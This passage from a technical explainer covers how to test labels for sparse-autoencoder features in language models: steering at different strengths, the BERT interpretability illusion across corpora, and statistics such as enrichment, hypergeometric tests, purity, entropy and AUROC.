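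Papers still differ in which examples they use to label features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) labels each feature from its 10 highest-activating sentences. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. It then tests each label on up to 50 active examples from those quarters and 50 random inactive ones, all from articles not used to write the label. A mixture like this shows the labeller both extreme and ordinary cases, but the labeller needs to know which are which, because ten top examples out of thirty would otherwise suggest that a third of the feature's activity looks like them.

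### Steering as a check on a label

Steering can show how a feature affects the output, which reading more activations can't. Templeton and colleagues regard it as compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses the features. To steer the model, they split the activation vector at every token into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, then set one feature in the reconstruction to a fixed value and leave the error unchanged.

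The model described itself as the bridge when this feature was set to ten times its maximum, which is strong evidence that the feature's direction has something to do with the bridge. But the result is weak evidence about the disputed activations. If a feature has a maximum of 10 and a typical activation of 1, setting it to ten times its maximum gives 100, a hundred times the typical value. Aizi counts the choice of such a high value among the ways the paper works around the feature's unclear behaviour at lower activations, and contrasts it with steering at a tenth of the maximum.

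Templeton and colleagues used such high values because they usually saw interesting results only outside the feature's normal range. Perhaps this is because related features would ordinarily be active at the same time. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum and found that the strength required varied from feature to feature. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

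Searching for an intervention strength that works is a sensible way to find out whether a feature can have an effect, but as a test of the feature's label it is selective in the same way as choosing which spans to quote. If a researcher tries eight strengths and reports the one at which the output fits the label best, readers won't know what happened at the other seven. Paulo and colleagues point out that a strong enough intervention can also make almost any feature look interpretable, because it forces the model to produce the same few words regardless of the prompt. They therefore recommend comparing features at the same intervention strength, measured by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token predictions rather than by the feature's activation.

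### A label that holds at some strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested whether a feature's label still fits when the steering strength changes. Their grid crosses a range of strengths with three conditions: steering one feature, steering several together, and adding a random direction. Their main example is a feature of the small language model Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct. They had labelled this feature "AI self-disclaimer" because its top-activating contexts contained phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions".

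They added the feature's direction to the model's activations at five strengths, where a negative strength means subtracting it. For scale, the activation vectors at that layer had an average length of about 1,577. At each strength, the model answered eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each. The table gives the share of the 96 answers that contained a disclaimer and the share that passed a check for repeated phrases and limited vocabulary.

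| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 0% |

Removing the "disclaimer" feature at −1,000 removed nearly all the disclaimers, so a test at that setting alone would have supported the label. If the label were right, adding more of the feature at +500 should have kept the number of disclaimers high, but it fell by more than half, and the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. The same rise and fall appeared on eight other introspective prompts, where disclaimers were less common to begin with.

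The failure at +500 is less clear than it looks, because only 12 of the 96 answers passed the check. Most of the others kept repeating phrases about pondering. A standard test for broken output, which looks for very short answers and words or characters repeated in a row, had flagged none of them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge that the new voice is fully coherent in only a minority of answers. They consider a Gemma 2 2B feature their clean case. Its label was also about AI disclaimers, along with comparisons to humans. Steering at a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The vocabulary was almost as varied as before, and 88.9% of the answers passed the check.

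The Gemma result is cleaner but undermines the label less. Disclaimers became rarer when the researchers subtracted the feature and stayed at 97.2% when they added a moderate amount, as expected of a disclaimer feature. The label was incomplete, because nothing in it suggested the "we" voice. Most of the answers at −200 contained both a disclaimer and the "we" voice, so one voice did not simply replace the other.

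The Qwen label may also have summarized its top contexts poorly. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the four highest-activating samples to two independent copies of Claude Opus 4.7 without showing them the original label. Neither wrote "AI self-disclaimer", although half of the samples opened with a disclaimer. Both described introspective reflection on personal thoughts, which fits the contemplative voice at +500 much better than the original label does. The top contexts also came from the model's answers to introspective prompts, not from a broad corpus. A more careful reading of the same samples, or a wider set of samples, might have produced a label that held at more strengths.

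Two other Qwen features show why reading the whole range also requires checking for broken text. For one labelled "humans creating art", the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1,000 to 98.6% at +500, and the text stayed mostly coherent. For one labelled "metaphysical questions", the share fell from 51.4% at +500 to 1.4% at +1,000. At that strength, 88.9% of the answers were loops or strings of unrelated tokens, so the fall is not good evidence of another change of voice.

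No one yet knows how common such changes of voice are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features with a rule they had fixed in advance. It flagged one, which turned out to be producing words separated by commas. They don't conclude that changes of voice are rare, because Qwen was already repeating itself at the strengths where one might have appeared, and because the rule could not have detected even their own main example. The study shows, for two features of two small models, that a label can hold at one strength and fail at another.

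### Steering several features, or none in particular

Steering one feature at a time can also miss what features do together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the disclaimer feature and two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they subtracted all three at once, the model sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes. One explanation is that the remaining features compensate when only one is subtracted.

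Any large change to a model's activations is likely to change its output, so these results need a comparison with directions that have no label. Invented codes of this sort appeared 7 times in 72 answers with the three features, but only 6 times in 2,400 answers with random directions that distorted the activations about as much. Five other sets of three features produced none in 360 answers, though they damaged the text in other ways. The pattern therefore seems specific to these three features. However, the random directions reduced the variety of the vocabulary by about a third and sometimes changed the subject of an answer. A change of subject after steering is therefore poor evidence for a label unless random directions rarely lead to the same subject.

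### Averages that hide opposite effects

Even with a well-chosen steering strength, an average over prompts can mislead. Suppose a researcher steers a model on ten prompts and measures the change in a score for how likely it is to apologise. The score rises by 2 on seven prompts and falls by 1 on the other three. The average is a rise of 1.1, but the summary "the feature makes the model apologise" would leave out the three prompts on which steering made an apology less likely. A test on only two or three prompts might include none of these, especially if the researcher chose prompts that seemed likely to work.

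Steering vectors, which researchers usually calculate from contrasting examples instead of taking them from an SAE, often have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) introduced the term "anti-steerability" for this opposite effect. In many of the datasets with this problem, almost half of the inputs were affected. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that vectors trained with every type of prompt it compared had the intended effect on average, but 29% to 43% of the samples moved in the opposite direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the same range and reports 3% to 50% on individual datasets. These figures can't be applied to SAE features, whose directions come from a different method,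 but a positive average for a feature could also hide opposite effects on individual inputs.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an SAE feature with this problem. The feature seemed important when a model had to name the recipient of a gift, and interventions on it supported this when averaged across all the sentences. But its activations showed that it was involved only when the sentence names the giver before the recipient, as in "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The average was positive because the data mixed sentences that fit the explanation with sentences that did not.

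The post recommends reporting the variation between prompts as well as the average. A researcher who already suspects a cause, such as the order of the names, can check how much of the variation it accounts for. Its author warns against p-hacking by trying one possible cause after another until something fits, and against deleting awkward prompts until the results agree.

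## Patterns that change with the corpus

When researchers sample weaker activations, a feature's label can still depend on the choice of corpus, because the weak spans come from the same texts as the strong ones. Before the SAE work described so far, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021) found this dependence in single neurons and in randomly chosen directions.

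### One neuron and three labels

Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences by how strongly they activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top sentences included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences included several that opened with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940 or Everton football club discussing a new stadium in 2006. In a third corpus, taken from novels, top sentences described people taking things out of a briefcase or a pocket.

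A researcher with only the Quora list would probably have labelled the neuron "meanings of songs", and one with only the Wikipedia list might have called it "dated historical events". Each label fits the list it came from but wouldn't help anyone predict the other.

### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth corpus, a random sample of Wikipedia, for a total of 624,712 sentences. They represented each sentence by a single vector of 768 numbers, the last layer's activations at a marker that BERT adds to the start of the sentence. Each sentence's score in a direction $\mathbf{v}$ was the dot product

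$$s = \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the sentence's vector. For neuron 221, $\mathbf{v}$ has a 1 in that neuron's position and 0 everywhere else, so the score is just the neuron's activation. For a random direction, the entries of $\mathbf{v}$ are random, so nobody has a reason to expect it to stand for anything.

Six annotators then read lists of ten sentences, with two annotators per list. Each list contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus a list came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. A pattern could concern the subject, wording or form of the sentences, and it had to cover at least three of the ten.

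| | Neurons | Random directions | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 25 | 33 | 29 |
| Both annotators found a pattern | 80% | 82% | 14% |
| Only one did | 8% | 18% | 38% |
| Neither did | 12% | 0% | 48% |
| Average number of sentences that fit a pattern | 6.8 | 6.9 | 5.1 |

The annotators found fewer patterns in the random sets, so they were not simply imagining them. But they found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons, so a coherent top-ten list was no evidence that a neuron was a meaningful unit. The samples are too small to rule out a real difference of 10 or even 20 percentage points, although a coherent list would be strong evidence only if neurons had a large advantage over random directions.

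The random sets also show that a second reader reduces false positives. Single annotators found a pattern in 19 of 58 readings, about a third, while requiring two annotators to agree gives a false-positive rate of 14%. Annotators also varied widely in how readily they found patterns, from an average of 0.56 per list to 1.6.

Bolukbasi and colleagues grouped descriptions with the same meaning and counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the corpora. This figure is harder to interpret than the others because the paper gives no comparable figure for several lists from one corpus. Each neuron list in the table seems to come from a single corpus, since the counts for the separate corpora add up to 25 lists. Some of the 2.5 patterns may therefore reflect two people describing the same sentences differently.

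### Why a random direction looks meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the annotators, but mostly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content tend to have nearby vectors, and nearby vectors have similar scores in every direction. If $\mathbf{v}$ has length 1, then for any two sentences

$$|\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{y}| \le \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y} \rVert$$

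so their scores can't differ by more than the distance between them. When one question about a song scores very high, its close neighbours also score high, and they are probably about songs too.

The patterns change with the corpus because each corpus fills its own region of the vector space. The researchers found that a simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its vector. The sentences farthest in a given direction therefore fall in one cluster for Quora and a different one for Wikipedia.

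A rough analogy is trying to work out what "north" means from a list of one country's northernmost towns. In Italy these towns are Alpine and mostly German-speaking, while in Brazil they are tropical. Either list would show a pattern, because neighbouring towns resemble each other, but the pattern would come from the country.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of concept, which the same map can illustrate:

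- A **global concept** becomes more common as one moves in a certain direction from any starting point, as June days get longer the farther north one goes.
- A **dataset-level concept** has a direction that works only within the region of one corpus. Going north generally means colder weather in Italy but not in Brazil.
- A **local concept** is a cluster without a direction. There are German-speaking towns in northern Italy, but no compass direction leads to more and more German from everywhere on earth.

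Top-ten lists can't distinguish these three, because each can produce ten similar sentences. To look for global and dataset-level concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted 915 common tokens in each group. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce in four corpora at once, so BERT does seem to have some global concepts. But the tokens that changed steadily for the most neurons were a quotation mark and words such as "can", "is" and "are", which someone looking for a topic would easily miss.

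The evidence for local concepts is less direct. The researchers compared how similar a direction's top sentences were to each other and to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two similarity distributions overlapped by 0.026 on average where annotators had found a pattern and by 0.010 where they had not (p = 0.0004). This links patterns to clusters, but both overlaps are small, so it is weaker evidence that the patterns come primarily from clusters, as the paper concludes.

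Some sentences were also extreme in many directions. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. It closely resembles the questions that activated neuron 221, so that neuron's Quora list may reflect which questions are unusual on Quora more than it reflects the neuron. But outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

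Another defence of the "song" label is that novels and Wikipedia may contain few questions about the meaning of songs, so other sentences fill their top-ten lists. If so, the Quora sentences should score much higher than the rest. Across all neurons and pairs of corpora, the ranges of the top-ten activations overlapped 38% of the time. This defence is weak in those cases, because unrelated sentences activated the neuron about as strongly. In the other 62%, every sentence in one list scored higher than every sentence in the other. Merging those two corpora would produce a tidy top-ten list drawn from only one of them, so a larger corpus can hide the disagreement without resolving it.

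### Does the illusion carry over to SAE features?

An SAE feature's activation is also computed from a dot product, so ranking the feature's active tokens by activation is the same operation as ranking BERT's sentences by their score along a direction. If similar texts cluster together and each corpus has its own region of activation space, the feature's top spans can change with the corpus for the same reason.

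But SAE training picks directions on which most tokens score zero. BERT's neurons and random directions give every sentence a score, so there is always a top ten to interpret. An SAE feature can be silent on a whole corpus, and then there is nothing to build a story on. (Whether training also makes a feature's top list more trustworthy than a random direction's is a question for random baselines designed for SAEs.)

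*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* examined SAE features in two models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, using four corpora of 10,000 sequences, each 32 tokens long: the Pile, a mixed collection on which the SAEs had been trained; C4, which is cleaned web text; Wikipedia; and computer code from GitHub. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active in at least one corpus, only 190 were active in all four. Another problem was that 115 had fewer than ten activating sequences in every corpus, so their "top ten" consisted of every sequence that activated them, however weakly.

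For each corpus, a language model wrote a new label from the feature's top sequences. The paper gives the results for a few features, three of which appear here in shortened form.

| | Apertus 4081 | Apertus 63699 | Pythia 7223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Titles and headings | Headings and titles | Bacteria, often in infections |
| C4 | The end of a phrase | Physical properties of objects | Diseases, viruses and bacteria |
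| Wikipedia | Passive constructions | Attributed statements or beliefs | Diseases and infections |
| Code | Assembly language | Assembly language | Computer viruses |

The first two features resemble neuron 221. Their labels nearly match each other on the Pile and on code, but differ on C4 and Wikipedia. A Pythia feature labelled as product descriptions on the Pile was, like the first two, labelled as assembly language on code. All three features may respond to assembly language, or the code corpus may contain a cluster of assembly files that many features activate strongly on, much as many BERT neurons activated strongly on the same odd questions from Quora.

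The third feature is more encouraging because changing the corpus improved its label. The label stays close to infection in three corpora, and on code it extends to computer viruses. A researcher who had read only the Pile would have called the feature "bacteria", which now seems too narrow. The word "virus" alone wouldn't explain the Pile label, so a broader label such as "infection, including the computer kind" is a reasonable hypothesis.

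These are examples that the researchers selected, so they don't show how often labels change. The paper also measures how similar each feature's labels are across corpora, using a model that turns each label into a vector. It reports an average similarity of 0.824 for Apertus, on a scale where identical labels score 1. This is poor evidence that labels usually agree, because the four labels for feature 4081 average 0.814 despite having no obvious concept in common.

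The problem didn't show up in automated scores either. Feature 63699's four labels scored between 0.68 and 0.82 on simulation, a test in which a language model uses a label to predict how strongly texts will activate the feature. Each label predicted activations fairly well on its own corpus, and "dated historical events" would presumably have done the same for neuron 221 on Wikipedia sentences.

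*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* is mainly about how stable such scores are. It measures this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, and treats anything below 0.5 as poor. When the corpus changed, the correlation for simulation scores was 0.03 on Pythia and 0.16 on Apertus. For detection, a simpler test of whether the label separates activating texts from others, it was 0.15 and 0.41. Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69, so they did not show the changes in individual features.

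Much of this instability also appears within a single corpus, so it is not enough to show that the features mean different things in different corpora. When the researchers repeatedly drew ten sequences at random from a feature's top 100 on the Pile, the correlation for simulation was slightly below zero on both models. One Pythia feature received almost the same algebra label in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Detection scores are better evidence that the corpus itself has an effect. On Pythia, the corpus accounted for 60% of the variance that the study divided among five sources, compared with 20% for the random draw and 1% for the type of SAE.

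### A hallucination feature on a second corpus

In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) tested a feature's label on a second corpus. They wanted to detect hallucinations, which they define as claims a model makes that aren't supported by the documents it was given. They looked for SAE features that predicted these errors in RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked them. One of the most predictive features in Llama 3.1 8B was feature 22790.

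GPT-5 labelled the feature "unsupported numeric/time specifics" after seeing 24 examples, 12 with the highest activations and 12 from across the activation range. In one example, the model wrote "at the age of 34" when the source gave no age. GPT-5 had been told in the prompt that the feature was related to hallucination and asked which kind, if any, the feature detected, so the word "unsupported" came partly from the prompt.

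Xiong and colleagues' second corpus was 10,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations on which the SAE had been trained. They report that the feature's top examples again came where the model was about to write specific numbers or dates that were likely to be hallucinated. The two examples they print are a medical summary that mentions symptoms "for the past two days" and a German summary of a phone bill for March 2023.

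These examples support the part of the label about numbers and times, which held up in a different kind of text and even in another language. They are much weaker evidence for "unsupported", because the chatbot conversations had no hallucination labels and a phone bill may well state its month. Xiong and colleagues don't report how many of the top examples they checked against the source, or how often the feature activated on correct numbers. On this evidence, the label "about to write a number or date" also fits both corpora.

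Steering provides some evidence for the fuller label. When the researchers raised the feature to 20 after the words "at the age of", the model continued with "an unspecified age", whereas at 0 it made up the age 25. A feature that only signaled that a number was coming would probably not have this effect. The researchers also edited the source documents for a related feature, 37877, which they describe as detecting ungrounded numbers. Its activation fell when the edited source agreed with the model's output and stayed high when it still disagreed. Feature 22790 needs to be tested the same way, because this test keeps the number in the output fixed and changes only whether the source supports it.

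### What agreement between corpora establishes

When a feature gets the same label on two corpora, the pattern is less likely to be a cluster that happens to lie at the edge of one of them, and the more the corpora differ, the less likely this is. The Pile and C4 both contain a lot of general web text, so a label that holds on both has weaker support than one that holds on Wikipedia and code. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the reader already knows the first label, as Xiong and colleagues did when they looked at the chatbot conversations, because a reader who expects invented dates will be inclined to see them. It would be better to have someone label the second corpus's top spans without knowing the first label, and then compare the two labels.

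Even blind agreement covers only the spans that people read, so it doesn't show what the feature does at lower activations or how often it misses the concept. Two corpora can also both fail to separate the same two interpretations. The top spans of the invented feature were all casual speech in which people took back something they had just said. Film dialogue and podcast transcripts would probably both support "taking back something just said", but they would support "small words of casual speech" equally well, since people on podcasts also say "wait" and "sorry".

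Disagreement between the corpora is also ambiguous. The label may be wrong, as "meanings of songs" seems to be, or too narrow, as "bacteria" was for feature 7223. The concept may also be missing from the second corpus, so that the top list there contains only weak activations. Printing the activations next to the spans helps identify this last case. If the top spans reach 9 in one corpus and 0.8 in the other, strong activations are being compared with weak ones, and the same disagreement would probably appear between strong and weak activations within the first corpus.

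A second corpus is most useful when the rival labels imply different activations on it. For the invented feature, newspaper corrections would work well because they retract earlier statements in formal language. For feature 22790, one could use answers in which every number appears in the source. RAGTruth already includes human judgements of which answers are supported, so that comparison needs no new corpus, only a count of the feature's activations in supported and unsupported answers.

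## How the top spans divide among classes

If a corpus has class labels, a researcher can test part of a feature's interpretation by counting how many of its top spans come from each class. The word "unsupported" in the label of the hallucination feature, 22790, implies that the feature's top spans come from unsupported answers more often than randomly selected spans would. To check this, the researcher compares the proportion of top spans that come from unsupported answers with the base rate for that class. This takes a few minutes, but whether the result supports the interpretation depends on assumptions that can fail.

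### From a reading to a prediction

Suppose a language model has answered 100,000 maths problems, half of them incorrectly. A researcher reads a feature's top 20 spans, each from a different answer, and labels the feature "doubting the answer". As evidence she quotes four spans like "wait, that can't be right", all from wrong answers.

If the feature responds to doubt, as she suggests, wrong answers should fill more than half of its top 20, since one would expect more doubt in wrong answers than in right ones. If they fill only about half, the four quotations don't support the link with mistakes. A feature unrelated to mistakes would also have about ten wrong answers in its top 20, and there are 210 ways to choose four quotations from ten.

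Doubt could turn out to be more common in right answers than in wrong ones, because a model that stops to doubt a step may find its mistake and correct it. Unless the researcher has written down which class she expects, she can explain 15 top spans from wrong answers by saying that the feature tracks mistakes, or 15 from right answers by saying that it tracks careful checking.

Even if doubt is more common in wrong answers, the difference may be small. Suppose 30% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones contain some doubt. A feature that responded perfectly to doubt, and equally strongly in both classes, would have an average of 12 wrong answers in its top 20. An unrelated feature would have 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so 20 spans are too few to tell the two apart. A four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 150 spans.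 A class count near the base rate therefore doesn't support the reading, but it doesn't refute it either.

A more modest label, "words of hesitation", fits the same quotations and predicts nothing about which answers are wrong.

### Class share, enrichment and chance

If $m$ of the top $k$ spans belong to a class, its class share is $m/k$. Dividing this by the base rate $p$ gives the enrichment:

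$$E = \frac{m/k}{p}$$

An enrichment of 1 means the class is as common among the top spans as in the whole corpus. The highest possible value is $1/p$, so a class that makes up 75% of the corpus can't exceed 1.33 even if it fills the entire list.

Enrichment doesn't take account of luck, which matters with only 20 spans. The hypergeometric test does this by treating the top $k$ as a random draw, without replacement, from $N$ spans of which $K$ belong to the class. The probability of drawing at least $m$ from the class is

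$$P(X \ge m) = \sum_{j=m}^{k} \frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{k-j}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

When $N$ is much larger than $k$, removing a few spans hardly changes the proportions of the rest, and the simpler binomial formula gives almost the same answer:

$$P(X \ge m) \approx \sum_{j=m}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

The hypergeometric and binomial formulas give nearly the same probabilities for 100,000 spans, but the difference matters for a small corpus. If 50 of 100 spans belong to the class, the chance that at least 15 of the top 20 do is 0.011 by the hypergeometric formula and 0.021 by the binomial one.

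The table applies the binomial formula to four lists of 20 spans.

| Spans from the class | Base rate | Expected number | Enrichment | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 10 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 50% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 75% | 15 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 10% | 2 | 6.0 | 0.00000006 |

If 12 of a feature's top 20 spans come from a class with a base rate of 50%, they are a majority, but one unrelated feature in four would have at least that many. Fifteen are fairly good evidence of a link, provided that the researcher chose the feature and the class beforehand (anyone who tests many features has to correct for that). If the base rate is 75%, 15 is the expected number and is no evidence of a link. Twelve spans from a class with a base rate of 10% are overwhelming evidence, even though the other eight come from outside the class, because an unrelated feature would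 have that many with a chance of only about 6 in 100 million. All four lists contain more than enough spans from the class to fill a paragraph with quotations.

These probabilities apply to a feature with no link to the class. They aren't the probability that an interpretation is wrong, and a tiny value can't show which of several interpretations linking the feature to the class is right.

### Purity and entropy

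Image researchers have used class labels this way more often than text researchers, perhaps because image datasets usually come with labels. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) trained a single SAE dictionary for several image and text models. For each feature, they took the $N$ images with the highest activations and calculated label purity, the share of those images that have the group's most common label.

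Average purity for one of the image models was 0.80 in the top 10 images, 0.70 in the top 50, 0.64 in the top 100 and 0.53 over all samples. A reader who looked at only the top ten images per feature would therefore considerably overestimate how consistent the features are.

Part of this fall is automatic, though, because purity is the share of whichever label turns out to be most common, and in a short list some label will usually be ahead by luck. If a dataset had two equally common labels, a feature unrelated to them would have an average purity of 0.62 in its top 10 spans and 0.54 in its top 100. If a class is named in advance, its own share is the better figure because it isn't inflated in this way.

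Purity also ignores the base rate. A label that applied to half of all images would give an unrelated feature a purity of about 0.5. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues warn instead that each image can have several labels, that the labels are incomplete, and that they may not match what a feature responds to. A feature's purity therefore can't prove whether it represents one concept. They use the figures mainly to compare their SAEs with an earlier method under the same labels. The earlier method's purity was lower at every $N$, falling from 0.60 to 0.42 for the same image model.

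Label entropy takes all the classes into account, not only the largest. If $q_c$ is the share of class $c$ among the top spans, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c$$

Entropy is 0 when all the spans belong to one class and 1 bit when two classes split them evenly. A split of 15 to 5 gives 0.81 bits and a split of 12 to 8 gives 0.97. Neither figure depends on the base rate, so the two lists of 15 in the table score equally well on entropy, although only one is evidence of a link. A list with 12 spans from a class whose base rate is 10% also scores as almost completely mixed.

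Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, computed the entropy with $q_c$ as the class's share of the total activation rather than its share of the images. If two classes have ten images each, with activations of 9 in one class and 3 in the other, the unweighted entropy is 1 bit and the weighted entropy is 0.81 bits. Published entropies are therefore comparable only if they use the same weighting.

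Lim and colleagues found that, among the features they could interpret, those with low entropy usually represented something specific, such as a single class of object. Higher entropy could mean that the images shared a style. But many high-entropy features, especially those that activated rarely and weakly, were uninterpretable. High entropy counts against a reading that names one class, but not against one like "pictures in this style", which might apply to any class.

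The list's length also affects purity in text. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond to a single word and its variants, using the tokens themselves as classes. A feature qualified only if one word filled at least 60% of its top $k$ places, its top token was a complete word, and the gap between its highest activation and the next was at least 30% of the highest.

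Cho and colleagues recounted the features of GPT-2 Small with different values of $k$ and the same thresholds. At $k = 5$, 219 features qualified, but only 171 did at $k = 7$ and 164 at $k = 10$. They explain that a feature may have one dominant word and a tail of others that a longer list reveals. Rounding may also contribute, because a 60% threshold requires five of seven places, or 71%, but exactly 60% at the other two lengths. Their main analysis found 364 features at $k = 20$, but it used a different export of the data, so the count doesn't show a rise after $k = 10$. About a quarter of the features that passed with five places failed with ten, so any claim about how many "pure" features an SAE has should include the value of $k$.

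### What else can tilt the count

The binomial and hypergeometric formulas assume that an unrelated feature's top spans are independent draws from the corpus. Several ordinary properties of text break this assumption.

One document may supply many of the top spans. Suppose 15 of the top 20 come from wrong answers, against a base rate of 50%, but nine of those 15 are pieces of one long answer. The list then covers only 12 answers, seven of them wrong. At the base rate, the chance of seven or more wrong answers out of 12 is 0.39, while the chance of 15 or more out of 20 is 0.02. Ranking whole documents by their maximum activation prevents this problem. Cutting documents into equal pieces makes rankings fairer in other ways but brings the problem back. A researcher can then keep only the highest span from each document and continue down the list until she has 20.

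Texts in one class may also be longer than those in another. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, studied 1,000 model-written solutions that had earned a high reward in training and 1,000 that had earned a low one. The high-reward solutions had a median length of 1,211 words and the low-reward ones 453. If these were also the averages, the high-reward class would make up half of the texts but 73% of the words. If a feature's strongest activations fell on words at random, about 15 of its top 20 spans would then come from that class. Judged against a base rate of 50%, this typical result would look like a 1-in-50 event. Taking one passage of fixed length from each text removes the difference in length, but discards text where the feature may have been active.

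A topic can also correlate with a class. Suppose half of all the maths answers are wrong, but 75% of the geometry answers are. A feature for geometry, with no connection to doubt, will have about 15 wrong answers in its top 20. The appropriate base rate for this feature is 75%, which can be found by counting the answers of each class within each topic.

Something similar may have happened with a feature that Nagilla and colleagues found to be among the best at separating high-reward from low-reward solutions. They label it "symbolic mathematics", and its top tokens include "matrix", "rows" and "theta". The label fits the tokens reasonably well, but it suggests that the two classes differ in how much symbolic mathematics they contain, not that the feature detects good reasoning. The classes also differed in format. A classifier given only a solution's length, whether its reasoning section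 was closed and whether it had a boxed answer would rank a high-reward solution above a low-reward one about 70% of the time, though this figure varied widely between test splits. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution was complete.

Wrong class labels usually make a real link between a feature and a class look weaker. Suppose a class makes up 10% of the spans and annotators mislabel one span in ten at random. Then 18% of the spans carry the label, and a top 20 that belongs entirely to the class will contain about 18 labelled spans. The apparent enrichment is 5, half the true value of 10. Errors that aren't random can make a link look stronger than it is. If a language model marks an answer wrong whenever it contains the word "wait", a feature for "wait" will look like a feature for mistakes.

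Finally, a researcher may decide how many spans to count after looking at the list. If the first five all come from wrong answers, she might stop there and report a chance of 0.03, even if only 12 of the full 20 come from wrong answers, which would give 0.25. If she checks after 5, 10, 15 and 20 spans and stops as soon as the chance falls below 0.05, an unrelated feature will pass 5.5% of the time at a base rate of 50%, compared with 2.1% if she had planned to check only at 20.

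The choice of feature can have a much larger effect. Nagilla and colleagues scored how well their classes separated, from 0 (overlapping) to 1 (fully distinct). The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features and 0.79 when they kept only the features that individually separated the classes and mapped them into a simpler space. They attribute the increase to the feature selection. Similarly, Xiong and colleagues picked feature 22790 because it predicted hallucinations in RAGTruth, so unsupported answers would probably be over-represented among its top spans there for that reason alone. The count should therefore use answers that played no part in choosing the feature.

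### Features whose top 20 mislead

A count with none of these problems still covers only 20 spans. The next table compares two invented features on 5,000 wrong and 5,000 right answers, with one span taken from each answer.

| | Feature C | Feature D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the top 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of at least this many | 0.59 | 0.000001 |
| Wrong answers that activate the feature | 2,000 (40%) | 1,020 (20.4%) |
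| Right answers that activate the feature | 500 (10%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.502 |

Feature C is active four times as often on wrong answers as on right ones, but its top 20 spans are split evenly between the two. This could happen if the feature responds to many expressions of doubt but most strongly to one stock phrase, such as "let me double-check", that appears equally often in the strongest spans from right and wrong answers. A researcher who counted only the top 20 would conclude that the feature had nothing to do with mistakes.

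Feature D has the opposite problem. Its top 20 spans all come from wrong answers, which would happen by chance about one time in a million. But those might be 20 answers that trail off into rows of question marks, while the feature's other 2,000 activations are split equally between the classes. In that case, the link with wrong answers is real but holds only at the highest activations.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the whole distribution. If one picks a wrong answer $w$ and a right answer $r$ at random, it is the probability that the wrong one has the higher activation, with ties counting half:

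$$\text{AUROC} = P(a(w) > a(r)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(a(w) = a(r))$$

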